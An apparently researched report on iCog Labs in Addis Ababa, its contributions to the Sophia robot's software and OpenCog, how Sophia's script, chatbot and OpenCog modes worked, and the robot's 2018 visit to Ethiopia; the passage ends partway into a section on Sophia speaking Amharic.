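# iCog Labs, the software of the Sophia robot, and Sophia's 2018 visit to Ethiopia

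## Sophia, Hanson Robotics and iCog Labs

Sophia is a humanoid robot with a soft, mobile face that Hanson Robotics, a company in Hong Kong, has exhibited around the world since 2016. Part of its software came from iCog Labs, a small firm in Addis Ababa whose engineers worked on an open-source AI project called OpenCog. The robot arrived in Addis Ababa at the end of June 2018 for a few days' visit. By then, AI researchers were arguing in public about whether its makers presented it honestly.

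The robotics designer David Hanson founded Hanson Robotics in Dallas in 2007 and moved it to the Hong Kong Science Park in 2013. Sophia followed several earlier robots. In 2005 Hanson put an Einstein head on a walking body from KAIST, a Korean research institute, and in 2015 the company showed Han, a talking head and shoulders that could recognise and copy facial expressions. The robots' faces commonly have a patented rubbery skin, which small motors underneath pull into smiles and frowns. Hanson based Sophia's face on the Egyptian queen Nefertiti, the actress Audrey Hepburn and his own wife, Amanda. He said he meant Sophia to keep old people company in nursing homes or to help crowds at large events, but it has mostly appeared on stages and in television studios.

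Hanson's team first switched on Sophia on 14 February 2016 and took it to the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, a month later. The robot became well known through interviews on American and British television, first on *60 Minutes* and then, in 2017, on *The Tonight Show* and *Good Morning Britain*. On 11 October 2017 it spoke briefly with the Deputy Secretary-General of the United Nations. On 25 October, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it was making Sophia a citizen, something no country had done for a robot. Hanson said the news surprised him, and critics soon asked why a machine should have rights that Saudi women lacked. In November the United Nations Development Programme named Sophia an Innovation Champion. Jewell (2018), who interviewed Hanson for the World Intellectual Property Organization the following September, introduced Sophia as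 a global cultural icon.

### OpenCog and Ben Goertzel

Sophia's link to Ethiopia is through the American AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his main project, OpenCog, a software framework for combining reasoning, language, motivation and robot control in one system. Most AI programs do one job, but OpenCog combines separate programs for separate jobs, which all read from and write to a single shared store of knowledge. This lets the reasoning program use what the language program has just produced. The first public code appeared in January 2008, and anyone may inspect, use or add to it.

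Its long-term aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across as wide a range of tasks as a person. Sophia does not have this ability. In a 2018 post about the robot, Goertzel described OpenCog as "still mostly in R&D phase" and wrote that most of Sophia's public appearances had run on a prepared script or a chatbot rather than OpenCog.

Goertzel held posts at all the relevant organisations. The Milken Institute's short biography, *Ben Goertzel*, lists him as chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, chairman of the OpenCog Foundation and chief executive of SingularityNET, a network built on a blockchain (a ledger shared among many computers) where developers can offer the services of their AI programs. TWIML's profile, *Ben Goertzel*, describes him as the leader of the software team behind Sophia. He also co-founded iCog Labs, which listed him as chief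 scientific advisor on an older page about its leadership. The Org's *Ben Goertzel*, an entry in an online staff directory and not strong evidence, gives June 2017 as the start of his SingularityNET job and March 2019 as the end of his Hanson job. If those dates are right, he held all these positions when Sophia went to Ethiopia.

Goertzel was chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which bought the software, and had also helped to found iCog Labs, one of the firms that wrote it. Such ties are not unusual in a small field, and this one largely explains why a Hong Kong robotics company had programmers in Addis Ababa. It also gives Goertzel, whose accounts of iCog Labs are the fullest available, a stake in the lab's reputation.

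### How the lab began

The other founder was Getnet Aseffa (also spelled Assefa). This report calls him Getnet because Ethiopians go by their given names. In 2011 he became enthusiastic about the Singularity, the idea that accelerating technology will soon produce machines far more intelligent than people, and he began to hold public seminars on it in Addis Ababa. Goertzel (2012) writes in *Four Days at the Frontiers of Ethiopian Futurism* that each seminar drew around 700 people. An editor at the futurist website KurzweilAI introduced the two men by email, and in September 2012 Goertzel stopped in Ethiopia for four days on one of his regular trips between Washington and Hong Kong. Getnet had invited him to help plan the country's first AI research lab.

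Goertzel saw a business opening there. He thought computer science teaching was reasonably strong, but jobs were scarce and a programmer earned perhaps 100 to 200 US dollars a month. He also saw obstacles. His hotel's internet connection was slower than any he had used for years, and he learned that a faster one was available in the city but expensive. Shipping a $5 electronic part from abroad could cost $100.

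The money came from Sander Olson, a technology blogger and investor in Maryland. Goertzel (2014) explained why the lab needed it in *Hello from Jeffrey Epstein's Foundation*, an email exchange that the US Justice Department later released. He was confident of finding Western customers for cheap Ethiopian programming, but the programmers Getnet introduced to him knew little about AI and had not worked with the tools that open-source teams use to share code. They needed training before they could earn anything, and Olson paid for it. The lab paired each recruit with an experienced OpenCog developer, usually in Hong Kong, and relied heavily on free online courses. In early 2014, two of the first Ethiopian programmers moved to the OpenCog team at Hong Kong Polytechnic University.

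In the same emails, Goertzel corrected staff at the foundation of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, which wanted to publish an article about iCog Labs. He said that Epstein's money had gone to OpenCog's work in Hong Kong, where it helped to meet a 10 per cent matching requirement on a government grant, and that none had gone to iCog Labs as of August 2014. He added that he would welcome Epstein's support for the lab.

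Accounts differ on the founding year. The company gives 2013, as does Undark's *In Artificial Intelligence, Young Ethiopians Eye a Fertile Future* (2018), a magazine report from the lab. The report adds that the company started with $50,000 and four programmers. *Artificial Intelligence Catches Fire in Ethiopia*, a glowing article of August 2015 that iCog Labs reposted from another website, Technomoy, gives 2012. Most likely, some people count from Goertzel's visit and others from the opening of the business. The name also changed. Tseagye's *Artificial Intelligence In Addis*, a piece for a city magazine in November 2013, still called the company Addis AI Lab and described its research as work outsourced by Goertzel's OpenCog project. By the following July, Goertzel was telling correspondents that it was now iCog Labs.

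### Living on contracts

The founders planned to take on AI jobs for foreign companies and use the profits to fund research on OpenCog. Goertzel believed that OpenCog's design could lead to human-level AI, but that this might take hundreds more person-years of expert programming. No giant technology company was offering to pay for that. At Ethiopian wages, private investors or even a consulting business that put its own revenue into the project could afford it, though the lower cost was no evidence that the design would work.

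Hanson Robotics was a customer of iCog Labs by August 2014, a year and a half before Sophia was first switched on. When the robot appeared, the Ethiopian lab was already working on the software framework that Hanson's chief scientist wanted to use in it. The lab's other customers in August 2014 were in Hong Kong, the United States, Taiwan and Australia, and wanted studies of the genetics of long life, automated accounting or educational games. By 2018, according to Undark, its customers also included Huawei and Hershey Foods. In Africanews' *Ethiopia aims to become Africa's artificial intelligence (AI) giant* (2018), Getnet called iCog one of the strongest AI outsourcing companies in Africa.

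iCog Labs was still a very small business. Karas-Delcourt, in *The Ethiopian AI Geeks Building Cutting-Edge Robots*, a translation of a French newspaper report from November 2015, reports a turnover of almost 140,000 euros a year and no state support. According to the Technomoy article from that August, the lab had 25 software engineers. If both figures are right, it took in about 5,600 euros a year per engineer, or about 470 a month, which had to cover rent and equipment as well as pay. Such a firm could survive only where salaries were near the level Goertzel had noted in 2012.

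Frequent power cuts and an erratic, expensive internet connection made iCog's software work harder. Getnet told the French reporter that in the early days developers lost hundreds of lines of code at a time, so they learned to save their work almost every minute. The lab kept its servers in Germany. In September 2018 Getnet told Africanews that iCog had been paying one or two thousand dollars (he did not specify the period) for an internet connection too slow for video, though its speed had just doubled. He also complained that Ethiopia's investment office had no category for software exporters and so offered them no incentives.

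Sources disagree on how many people worked at iCog Labs in 2018. The company's profile on Ethiojobs, a recruitment site, lists 21 programmers and engineers on full-time contracts. Undark reported "dozens" of developers at their desks and said the team had grown twentyfold in five years, which would make 80, since it began with four. Almost Emerging's *These Tools Not Only Have The Power To Disrupt*, an interview with Getnet, gives a figure of more than 100 programmers. Interns, part-time staff and trainers may account for some of the difference. The company's figure of 21 is probably the best guide to its capacity for contract engineering, since it had no reason to understate its size.

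Some of these people worked on the lab's own projects instead of software for foreigners. From about 2014 the lab spent its own money on YaNetu, a tablet program in which an animated Ethiopian teacher teaches children reading, writing and basic mathematics. For a time ten programmers, a large share of the staff, worked on it. In 2018 the lab also started Solve IT, a national competition that taught young people coding and asked them to build something useful for their communities. One team at Mekelle University was working on a self-driving tractor.

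Some articles and reference pages wrongly name Betelhem Dessie, a young programmer who worked on the lab's educational projects, as the founder of iCog Labs. She was born in 1999, was about fourteen when the lab opened, and joined it as an intern in 2016. Undark described her in 2018 as one of Solve IT's project coordinators, and *Coder by age 10, software developer by 19*, in the Malala Fund's magazine Assembly, describes her as a project manager at the lab. The confusion probably comes from the similar name of the lab's coding school for children, iCog Anyone Can Code, which Betelhem led. *Time to do wonders on the web, says a young software developer* (Mulatu, 2020), a UNICEF profile, gives her title there as chief executive. The school later became a separate company and shortened its name to iCog. *AI in Ethiopia* (2025), a report from the mobile phone industry's association, GSMA, calls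 it an affiliate of iCog Labs. In 2026 Betelhem left the lab, took over ownership of the training company and renamed it gheero.

iCog Labs itself is still in business. On its website in November 2026 iCog Labs claims more than 200 experts and offices in Dubai and Addis Ababa, and names Getnet and Goertzel as its founders. Much of its research is on Hyperon, the successor to the original OpenCog. One team is rebuilding OpenPsi, the part that models needs and emotions and uses them to choose actions, and another works on a program that looks for frequent or surprising patterns in the shared store of knowledge. The products on show are a platform for research on ageing, an AI-assisted media site and an automated research assistant. The first of these, Rejuve, belongs to the group of companies around SingularityNET, so part of the lab's work still comes from Goertzel's circle. Hanson Robotics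 remains on the list of partners.

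## How Sophia's software worked

iCog Labs's engineers worked on OpenCog, but OpenCog did not always run Sophia. For any given occasion, Hanson's staff could use one of three control modes: a script, a chatbot or OpenCog. What a conversation with the robot showed about AI depended on which of them was running.

### The three control modes

Goertzel set out the modes in his 2018 post. Thomas Riccio repeated the list in *Sophia Robot* (2021) and added detail from inside Hanson Robotics. Riccio, a theatre professor in Dallas, began writing characters for Hanson's robots in 2005 and was the company's creative director from 2018 to early 2019.

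When Sophia ran on a script, people had written every word. Operators set its speech and gestures in advance with a tool called the timeline editor, mostly for speeches and occasionally for interviews with fixed questions. For a commencement speech at the Rhode Island School of Design, Riccio rehearsed the robot with the school's president, who also had lines in the script. Goertzel told Quartz in November 2017 that the software still used machine learning to fit facial expressions and pauses to the prepared text.

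The chatbot also depended on human writers, but the program chose which of their many reply templates to use and when, based on the context and what Goertzel called "a limited level of understanding". Occasionally it took an answer from a website or generated one at random from a statistical model. Quartz thought Sophia had probably used the chatbot in the *Tonight Show* interview. Goertzel said the popular product most like it was Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and that Sophia did not understand everything it was saying.

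OpenCog was mainly for research. Goertzel told Quartz that in this mode Sophia had no witty replies to draw on but could answer simple questions, such as whom it was looking at or whether a door was open. Sophia's makers sometimes showed this mode to an audience. At a 2016 conference on artificial general intelligence, much of Sophia's dialogue came from statistical models that fed their output through OpenCog. The models were trained on the novels of Philip K. Dick and composed sentences by imitating his word patterns.

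Goertzel said that most public appearances had used the script or the chatbot, but he gave no count. Riccio says that 90 per cent of events were scripted in the early days, and that operators later switched between script and chatbot within one event. Goertzel also wrote that he and Hanson preferred the modes in which they could not predict the robot's next line. Those modes were probably hard to use at the events Sophia was booked for, since a keynote speech or a short television slot leaves little room for a wrong answer.

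### One exchange, step by step

*A Neuro-Symbolic Humanlike Arm Controller for Sophia the Robot* (Hanson, Imran and colleagues, 2020) outlines a typical unscripted exchange. Audrey Brown, one of Sophia's first character writers, described several of the same steps to Riccio in 2018, so the outline probably also holds for the time of the Ethiopian visit.

Sophia's software first finds a person in the camera images and directs the head and eyes so that the robot appears to make eye contact and smile. It then compares the person's face with a stored set, which held about 30 people in 2019. If there is a match, Sophia can greet the person by name.

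When a person spoke, the robot sent the recording over the internet to Google's servers, which returned the words as one line of lowercase text without punctuation. Brown said that most failures happened at this point. The recogniser worked best with American English, and even some British people put on an American accent to get better answers. It usually failed on long sentences with several clauses.

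The dialogue program searches the text for words it has rules about and selects a reply. For a factual question, such as who is president of Argentina, it can look up the answer on the web. A speech synthesiser from CereProc then turns the reply into sound, in a voice made for Sophia. The synthesiser also supplies a timed list of mouth shapes, which is needed to keep the lips in sync with the words.

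The last step is animation. Blender, a free animation program, stores the facial expressions and gestures. ROS (Robot Operating System), open-source software that passes messages between a robot's parts, carries the commands to more than 30 small motors, many of them attached to the inside of the face. On the 2020 version, software picked gestures by keywords in the sentence and varied them slightly at random so that they did not look mechanical.

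All this takes time, and a silent, motionless robot soon looks broken. Sophia therefore made prepared movements while it waited, such as tilting its head or furrowing its brow. Riccio, who works in theatre, writes that these movements create an illusion of thinking. The audience could mistake a delay caused by a slow internet connection for thought.

HEAD (the Hanson Environment for Application Development), the main control software of Hanson's robots, connected all of these parts. The plan to connect it with OpenCog was older than Sophia. In *A software architecture for generally intelligent humanoid robotics*, Goertzel, Hanson and Yu (2014) proposed using ROS and Blender to link Hanson's robots to this kind of AI system.

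### The rules and the people who wrote them

The chatbot's replies came from rules in ChatScript, an open-source language that the programmer Bruce Wilcox created for chatbots. The manual, ChatScript (2011), calls each exchange a volley, as in tennis. The user enters one or more sentences, and the program returns one or more. The following rule illustrates the style but does not come from Sophia's files.

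`u: LEARNING ( how * you * learn ) I learn by talking to people like you.`

The `u:` makes the rule apply to both questions and statements, which is useful when the recogniser leaves out question marks. `LEARNING` is only a label. The brackets hold the pattern, in which each asterisk stands for any number of words or none, and the rest of the line is the reply. The pattern matches "How do you learn things?" but not "Who taught you that?", which asks nearly the same thing, so somebody has to write another rule for it. The quality of a chatbot like this depends on how well its writers predict what people will say.

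GHOST, OpenCog's own dialogue system, accepts rules in the same form. According to OpenCog's description of the code, it can also take in what the robot sees and control how it moves. With two invented commands, the rule above might become:

`u: LEARNING ( ^face_in_view() how * you * learn ) ^smile() I learn by talking to people like you.`

The robot can now give the reply only when its cameras have found a face, and it smiles as it speaks. A person still wrote the reply in advance.

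Hanson's writers also wrote material to cover for the software's failures. For an earlier robot modelled on Einstein, Riccio wrote an apology for when the software lost track of the conversation, in which the robot said it had been thinking about how black holes bend time and space. Sophia's backstory made it an eager innocent, only a few years old and still learning, and people were more forgiving of its mistakes as a result. Brown turned the trouble with accents into a character trait by making Sophia impatient for the rest of the world to catch up. Hanson Robotics acknowledges on its questions-and-answers page that a team of writers sometimes writes Sophia's lines.

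### A question about learning, a reply about Bitcoin

The limits of this method showed in November 2017 at Web Summit, a large technology conference in Lisbon. Jim Edwards, the founding editor of Business Insider UK, asked Sophia some unplanned questions while Goertzel stood by as its handler. Edwards recounts in *An interview with the artificially intelligent robot Sophia* that some of the replies were good. When he asked whether it had seen *Blade Runner*, it asked whether he meant the film or the book by Philip K. Dick. But when he asked "How do you learn things?", it replied "What are your opinions on the Bitcoin bubble?" When he later asked how it knew when to ask him something, it replied only "Alright".

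Nobody has published a log of the conversation, so any explanation of the Bitcoin reply is inference. Most likely, no rule matched the recogniser's output, so the program used a line meant to start a new topic. Edwards had the impression that Sophia changed the subject when it ran into difficulty. Bitcoin may have come up because the dialogue system used data from the internet, including cryptocurrency prices, to choose its replies, as Quartz reported that month. Edwards had spoken on a panel about Bitcoin earlier that day, which made the choice look cleverer than it was, since the robot could not have had that information.

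The *Blade Runner* answer deserves the same caution. A humanlike robot was likely to be asked that question often, and a writer who expected it could prepare the reply in a minute. When Edwards followed up by asking how the book and film differ, Sophia replied with an unrelated question about spending time with robots.

### What OpenCog added

OpenCog's developers wanted to do more than use stored replies. The system keeps its shared knowledge in the AtomSpace, a database of items and the links between them. A link can join any number of items or other links.

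OpenPsi, the part that models needs and emotions, chooses what the robot does next. Each of its rules links a context, an action and a goal. For example, a rule might hold that if somebody is looking at the robot, greeting them will help satisfy a need for company. OpenPsi finds the rules whose context fits the present situation and favours those that serve the most pressing goals. It began as a version of MicroPsi, which the AI researcher Joscha Bach developed from a psychological theory by Dietrich Dörner. In *Loving AI*, Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues (2017) report adding ideas from another theory, in which emotions arise as a person judges what events mean for their needs and values. The simulated emotion affects the robot's choice of action, facial expression and tone of voice. OpenCog's maintainers criticised OpenPsi as a "mashup of two unrelated ideas", a general planner and a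 model of human psychology, and listed separating the two as work still to be done.

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) is OpenCog's system for reasoning with uncertain statements. It gives each statement a strength, which is roughly a probability, and a measure of how much evidence supports it. Suppose 90 per cent of a museum's visitors are students, 80 per cent of students speak English, and 50 per cent of non-students do. PLN's version of the syllogism then gives the share of visitors who speak English as 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 77 per cent. This calculation assumes that students who visit the museum are as likely to speak English as students in general, and that the same holds for non-students.

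In 2016 Hanson's team had the robot Han do simple syllogisms with PLN. Goertzel later called the logic trivial and said the demonstration was mostly an exercise in getting the parts to work together. That seems right, since any computer can do a syllogism, and the hard part is converting a spoken sentence into a logical statement and back.

OpenCog also had little information from the robot's senses to reason about. The public code for this sent it the positions of faces in three dimensions, the names of any that other software had recognised, and the direction and loudness of sounds. It sent no other description of a scene, though Hanson's private software may have done more. The developers used the public code daily from 2015 and could start it on Han or on a version of Sophia. OpenCog's maintainers wrote that OpenCog needed a much better visual system and that it recognised known faces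 only with difficulty. They also wanted it to detect the pitch of a voice, the length of pauses, applause, laughter and loud bangs, and whether a room was light or dark.

### The Loving AI pilot

The best documented trial of Sophia with members of the public took place in Hong Kong in September 2017. It was part of Loving AI, a project to make robots that treat people with unconditional love and help them towards what the psychologist Abraham Maslow called self-transcendence. One at a time, ten people sat with Sophia in a private room for 10 to 15 minutes, talked about consciousness and feelings, and followed its instructions for meditation and relaxation. They filled in questionnaires on love, mood and resilience before and after, and wore a chest strap that recorded their heartbeat.

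Goertzel and colleagues report that, on average, participants felt more loving afterwards, especially towards robots, were in a better mood, and had slower heart rates. Participants did not report feeling more aroused, which the researchers took as a sign that they were not just giving the answers they thought the team wanted.

The trial had no control group, so it provides little evidence about the robot's effect. Sitting still and following a guided meditation would slow most people's hearts even if the voice were a recording. The argument from arousal is also weak, because a participant who wanted to please the makers of a meditation robot would be unlikely to report feeling agitated. The team also changed the robot during the trial, adding software on the night before the last three sessions that made Sophia blink when the participant did. The researchers called the results preliminary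 and inconclusive, though elsewhere in the same report they called the pilot "an exciting success".

In one session, Sophia malfunctioned and stopped giving instructions for about eight minutes. When the staff looked in through the door, the participant was sitting with his eyes closed. Sophia's eyes were closed too, because the new blinking software was copying him. He later described a transcendent experience. Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, suspected that the experience might have been less profound without the malfunction. If so, the silence and the humanlike face opposite helped him, and the dialogue software contributed nothing for those eight minutes.

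The 2017 report attributes the robot's intelligence to ChatScript, OpenCog and the new model of emotion. In a post the following year, Goertzel wrote that a relatively simple chatbot-type script had been in control, which was enough for such a narrow task. The two accounts can both be true if OpenCog supplied some supporting functions, but the pilot does not show what OpenCog could do as the main controller.

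A larger trial was running in 2018 at Sofia University in Palo Alto, California, this time with OpenCog in control. Goertzel wrote that the trial did not use OpenCog in a very sophisticated way, but that OpenCog let the team combine perception, speech and movement more flexibly. Much of the dialogue was probably the same as in the earlier trial, since developers had started in May to convert the project's ChatScript rules to GHOST. They did this in OpenCog's public repository *loving-ai-ghost* (2018), which they last changed in February 2019. The team presented a poster on the project at an AI conference workshop in 2018, but no full account of the larger trial's results seems to have followed.

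### From OpenCog to language models

In the same 2018 post, Goertzel announced that, after years of work, OpenCog had become stable enough in the previous few months to control Sophia in real time. OpenCog therefore cannot have been reliably running the robot live during its famous appearances of 2016 and 2017. Some public use may have followed. Osiris' *Plan*, an undated software project page that seems to reuse older text, describes GHOST as integrated with HEAD and in use for research trials and some public events.

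OpenCog controlled Sophia only briefly. OpenCog's maintainers declared the main repository obsolete as of 2021 and warned that some of the code would no longer compile. They also wrote that its contents were "very far" from artificial general intelligence and described it as a laboratory for combining different kinds of AI. By 2024, OpenCog's project page listed GHOST, PLN and the Sophia code among its abandoned parts, but the AtomSpace was still in active development.

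Hanson Robotics had meanwhile moved to its own platforms, first Sophia 2020 and then the Sophia Utility Platform. *Open Arms* (Hanson, Morales and colleagues, 2022) describes the Utility Platform as a set of neural networks under a rules-based controller that manages several dialogue programs. It mentions OpenCog only in a list of other frameworks that lack the full range of features a humanlike robot needs. Yet Hanson Robotics still said on its questions-and-answers page, which carries a 2023 copyright date, that OpenCog powered Sophia's brain and that the robot mostly conversed autonomously. The page was probably out of date by then, at least about OpenCog.

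Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, soon took over generating Sophia's replies. In May 2023 the journalist Sue Halpern shared a stage with Sophia at a festival in Colorado. She reports in *A New Generation of Robots Seems Increasingly Human* (Halpern, 2023) that each question went to a remote server running several language models, including ChatGPT, and the answer came back after a noticeable delay. During the delay, the robot waved its arms and cocked its head, much as Riccio had described.

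*Sophia the Robot* (Šura 2024), a master's thesis that David Hanson supervised, is the most detailed recent account. A supervising program passed each request to one of several models. Models on the robot's own computers, including Meta's Llama 3, handled routine talk, while harder questions went over the internet to OpenAI's GPT-4. Speech recognition for many languages also ran on the robot, with Google's service as a fallback. Sophia still used scripts in a "presenting" state for prepared performances, and had an "interacting" state for open conversation. In both states, an operator could use a web page to take over, trigger a gesture or choose where the robot looked. A model now generated Sophia's unscripted speech, whereas in 2018 the robot had mostly selected from lines by Hanson's writers.

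Hanson Robotics has published no comparable description for 2025 or 2026, but Sophia probably still runs on some mixture of scripts and language models. The robot is still performing. Baterna (2026), in *Live Hong Kong Concert Highlights How Creepy Humanoid Robots Really Are*, reported in June that it had sung original songs at a concert.

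## iCog Labs's share in the software and the 2018 visit to Addis Ababa

Engineers at iCog Labs wrote software for Hanson Robotics, which nobody seems to dispute. It is much harder to say how much they wrote and how much of it ran on Sophia, because some of the code was private and most public descriptions date from the week of the visit, when the people giving them had reasons to be generous to iCog Labs.

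### What people said iCog Labs had built

Getnet made the largest claim, at a technology expo in Addis Ababa on Tuesday 3 July 2018. *Humanoid Sophia makes real impact on young Ethiopian AI enthusiasts* (2018), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua published in China Daily, quotes him as saying that the lab built Sophia's "emotional activities, expressions and also an engine called cognitive engine". He said the engine would recognise a crowd Sophia saw as a gathering, a meeting, an event or an expo. He also said that the two companies had worked together for four years, which fits Goertzel's emails of August 2014. By September his claim was more modest. He told Africanews that iCog had "a part" in developing the emotions and expressions of leading robots.

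Officials and reporters mostly claimed less. Fitsum Arega, the prime minister's chief of staff, wrote on Twitter that developers at iCog Labs were part of Sophia's development. The Associated Press report *Ethiopia's new prime minister meets with humanoid robot* describes the software as "in part developed by Ethiopians". The South African Mail & Guardian's article *Ethiopia's Prime Minister got stood up — by a robot* (2018) credits iCog with some of the code. Neither Fitsum nor the Associated Press specified which part, and the Mail & Guardian quoted what Getnet had told Xinhua. All three probably relied on what iCog Labs or its partners had said, so they add little to Getnet's own statements.

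Karas-Delcourt makes the smallest and most specific claim, that in November 2015 Ethiopian developers were improving image recognition software and other items that made robots more intelligent. The English translation is garbled here but seems to count Hanson Robotics among the foreign customers. Hanson's team did not switch on Sophia until three months later, so the work must have been for its robots in general.

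iCog Labs gave more detail in its own company profile, Ethiojobs' *About iCog*, which dates from about 2018. It described its work for Hanson Robotics as "vision processing and perception software". The list includes a program called the CMT tracker, an eye tracker, software that identifies a speaker by voice, software that guesses a speaker's gender from speech, and "different object and situation recognition". All of these were still in development.

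That list does not include emotions or facial expressions. The profile credits Hanson Robotics with the expressive faces, and with integrating OpenCog into the robots after Goertzel became its chief scientist. If iCog's staff had built the emotions and the thinking part of a robot as famous as Sophia, the company would surely have said so when advertising itself to recruits. The profile is therefore fairly strong evidence against the broadest reading of Getnet's claim.

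### Looking for the cognitive engine

In his 2018 post on Sophia's software, Goertzel did not mention iCog Labs or describe any component called a cognitive engine. Getnet may have meant OpenCog itself, which its developers call a cognitive architecture. If so, "built" is too strong, because OpenCog's first public code appeared about five years before the lab opened. In its profile, the lab credits Goertzel and his team with what it calls the best parts, the AtomSpace and a program-learning tool named MOSES. iCog's programmers fixed bugs, made modifications and added features.

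He may instead have meant the "situation recognition" in the profile, which fits his example of the crowd better. Telling a meeting from an expo is mainly image classification, which a programmer could have attempted in 2018 by training a classifier on labelled photographs, without any general reasoning. But *ros behavior scripting*, OpenCog's public code for taking in sensory data from Hanson's robots, had no such recogniser. If iCog's engineers finished one, it was probably in the private repository that, according to Ethiojobs, only authorised programmers in Hong Kong and at iCog Labs could open.

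An argument among developers in August 2016 shows how little OpenCog could see. A programmer named Natnael Argaw had offered a "saliency detector" for Hanson's HEAD software, meant to notice whatever was most worth looking at. Linas Vepstas, an OpenCog developer, objected in *ROS NMPT Salience Detector* (2016) that it was really a motion tracker. He compared OpenCog to a blindfolded person who hears only that something important is happening in the upper left. He wanted the detector to report the size, speed and colour of what was moving. Something small, slow and black, for example, might be a fly, and something big, green and bouncing might be a balloon.

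Vepstas most wanted a signal for a sudden change in brightness. At demonstrations, people kept covering the robot's camera with a hand and asking whether it could see them, and OpenCog had no way to detect this. Goertzel replied that David Hanson had asked for the saliency detector because similar code had worked well on earlier robots, and that the team had to show "moderately cool stuff in the immediate term". Vepstas granted that turning the robot's head towards movement would make a demonstration livelier, but he compared it to the automatic doors of a 1960s supermarket.

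Getnet spoke almost two years later, and a separate image classifier would not have depended on improvements to OpenCog. Still, a system that could not detect a hand over its camera would have needed much improvement to recognise an expo. Natnael may have worked for iCog Labs, but the discussion does not identify his employer.

Of the items on iCog's list, only the CMT tracker can be matched by name to Hanson's public code. CMT is a published technique for following an object through a video by matching distinctive points on it from frame to frame. The installation notes in Hanson Robotics' *HEAD* list it as an optional camera tracker and explain how to fetch the latest version of the related vision code, but they do not name its programmers. The match still makes iCog's list more believable. It also gives an idea of the work, since a robot meant to keep eye contact needs software that can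 follow a moving person.

The best documented model of Sophia's emotions is the one that the Loving AI team built on OpenCog for the meditation trials. Goertzel and colleagues describe the project as a collaboration between Hanson Robotics, the OpenCog Foundation and the Institute of Noetic Sciences, a research organisation in California. Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, belonged to the last two. iCog programmers could have worked on the underlying OpenPsi code, which one of the lab's teams is now rebuilding. If they did, it would be fair to say that they contributed to Sophia's emotional software, but not that they built it.

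### Named programmers and their employers

One way to check the lab's share is to look for its staff among the people credited on papers and code, but an Ethiopian name does not show who employed the person.

Amen Belayneh was among the guests from abroad when iCog Labs hosted a visit in February 2015. Tsegay's account on the lab's own website, *AIs, Ethiopian Food and iCog Labs*, lists him as a programmer with the OpenCog team in Hong Kong. *Using Tononi Phi to Measure Consciousness of a Cognitive System While Reading* (Iklé, Goertzel et al., 2018) gives his affiliations as SingularityNET and Hanson Robotics, both in Hong Kong, and gives the same two for Misgana Bayetta, another OpenCog programmer.

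Amen may have been one of the two early recruits who moved from Addis Ababa to the Hong Kong team in 2014. If so, iCog Labs contributed by finding and training someone who later worked on Sophia for other employers, which is different from writing the robot's software in Ethiopia.

The 2018 paper is nevertheless direct evidence of work on OpenCog as it ran on Sophia. The team had OpenCog and its dialogue system, GHOST, lead part of a guided meditation, and recorded which items in the AtomSpace the software treated as most important from moment to moment. From these records they estimated phi, a measure of how far the parts of a system work as a whole, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed as a measure of consciousness. Phi was higher while Sophia was talking than while it watched the person meditate. Iklé and colleagues called their results preliminary, and some of the team doubted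 that phi measures consciousness as such.

Other OpenCog work had nothing to do with robots. Amen and Misgana also wrote *Speculative scientific inference via synergetic combination of probabilistic logic and evolutionary pattern* with eight co-authors (Goertzel, Geisweiller and colleagues, 2015). They used MOSES to find patterns in data on gene activity, and then used PLN, OpenCog's reasoning system, to generalise those patterns using a database of biological terms. This resembles iCog Labs's work for customers interested in ageing. Treating all Ethiopian work on OpenCog as work on Sophia would therefore count genetics research as robotics, and might count Hong Kong employees as iCog staff.

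Before 2018, audiences seldom saw even the OpenCog work meant for robots, because most of Sophia's appearances used a script or a chatbot. Perception software was probably used more often, since the robot had to find and follow faces however its speech was produced. iCog's less glamorous work, such as perception software, may therefore have affected what people saw more than its work on OpenCog did.

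The lab also had hardware to work with. Quartz Africa's *Futurists in Ethiopia are betting on artificial intelligence to drive development* mentions an earlier prototype of Sophia in the office, among desks covered in electronic components and robot body parts. Together with the four-year business relationship and the shared private repository, this hardware makes it very likely that iCog's engineers wrote working code for Hanson's robots. The fraction of Sophia's software they wrote is unknown. The repository's history would show who wrote each change, but it is not public.

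### The visit

Sophia landed in Addis Ababa on Friday 29 June 2018 without some of its parts because a bag had gone missing at Frankfurt airport. Africanews reported in *Sophia the robot misses dinner with Ethiopia PM after losing some parts* (2018) that the loss led to the cancellation of both engagements planned for that day, a press conference at the National Museum and a dinner with the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed. Getnet said that Sophia was fixable and that his team would find alternative parts.

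The missing bag turned up, and on Monday 2 July the robot met Abiy at the National Palace. It wore a kemis, a traditional Ethiopian dress. According to the Mail & Guardian, Abiy laughed in disbelief, shook his head now and then and exclaimed "very good!" Afterwards Sophia's handlers took it to a dinner with traditional dancing.

The other main engagement was the second International ICT Expo Ethiopia, held under the slogan "Transform Ethiopia". Reports differ on the dates. On the Friday, Getahun Mekuria, the minister of science and technology, said that Sophia would still appear at the expo on Saturday. But Africanews (2018), reporting on the meeting with Abiy, gave Monday as the opening day, and China Daily put Sophia's appearance on Tuesday. Sophia probably appeared on Tuesday 3 July, since a second outlet gave the same day and no later report mentions an appearance on Saturday. The minister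 may have been describing a plan that later changed.

The length of the stay is also uncertain. Before the trip, the Financial Express' *AI robot Sophia loses parts on way to Ethiopia* (2018), which drew on the BBC, described a three-day visit, and Africanews (2018) repeated the figure when it reported the end of the trip. Yet Friday to Tuesday is already five days, and on Wednesday 4 July the Mail & Guardian expected Sophia to stay a few more days.

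In *AI Robot Sophia Wows at Ethiopia ICT Expo*, a short television report for Voice of America, Diallo called the robot a big hit with visitors and dignitaries. China Daily reported that Sophia met more than 200,000 young enthusiasts on the Tuesday. That figure is hard to believe for one day, and the same article credits Sophia with more than two billion followers, over a quarter of the world's population. Africanews put the number of enthusiasts in the thousands, which is far more plausible. Getnet later recalled that "thousands and thousands of young kids" came to see Sophia, some of them from rural districts.

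### What Sophia said in Amharic

For the visit, iCog Labs programmed Sophia to speak Amharic, the working language of Ethiopia's federal government. Africanews said Amharic would be Sophia's first language other than English. This is iCog's best-documented work on Sophia itself, since several reports credit the lab with it and nobody else has claimed it.

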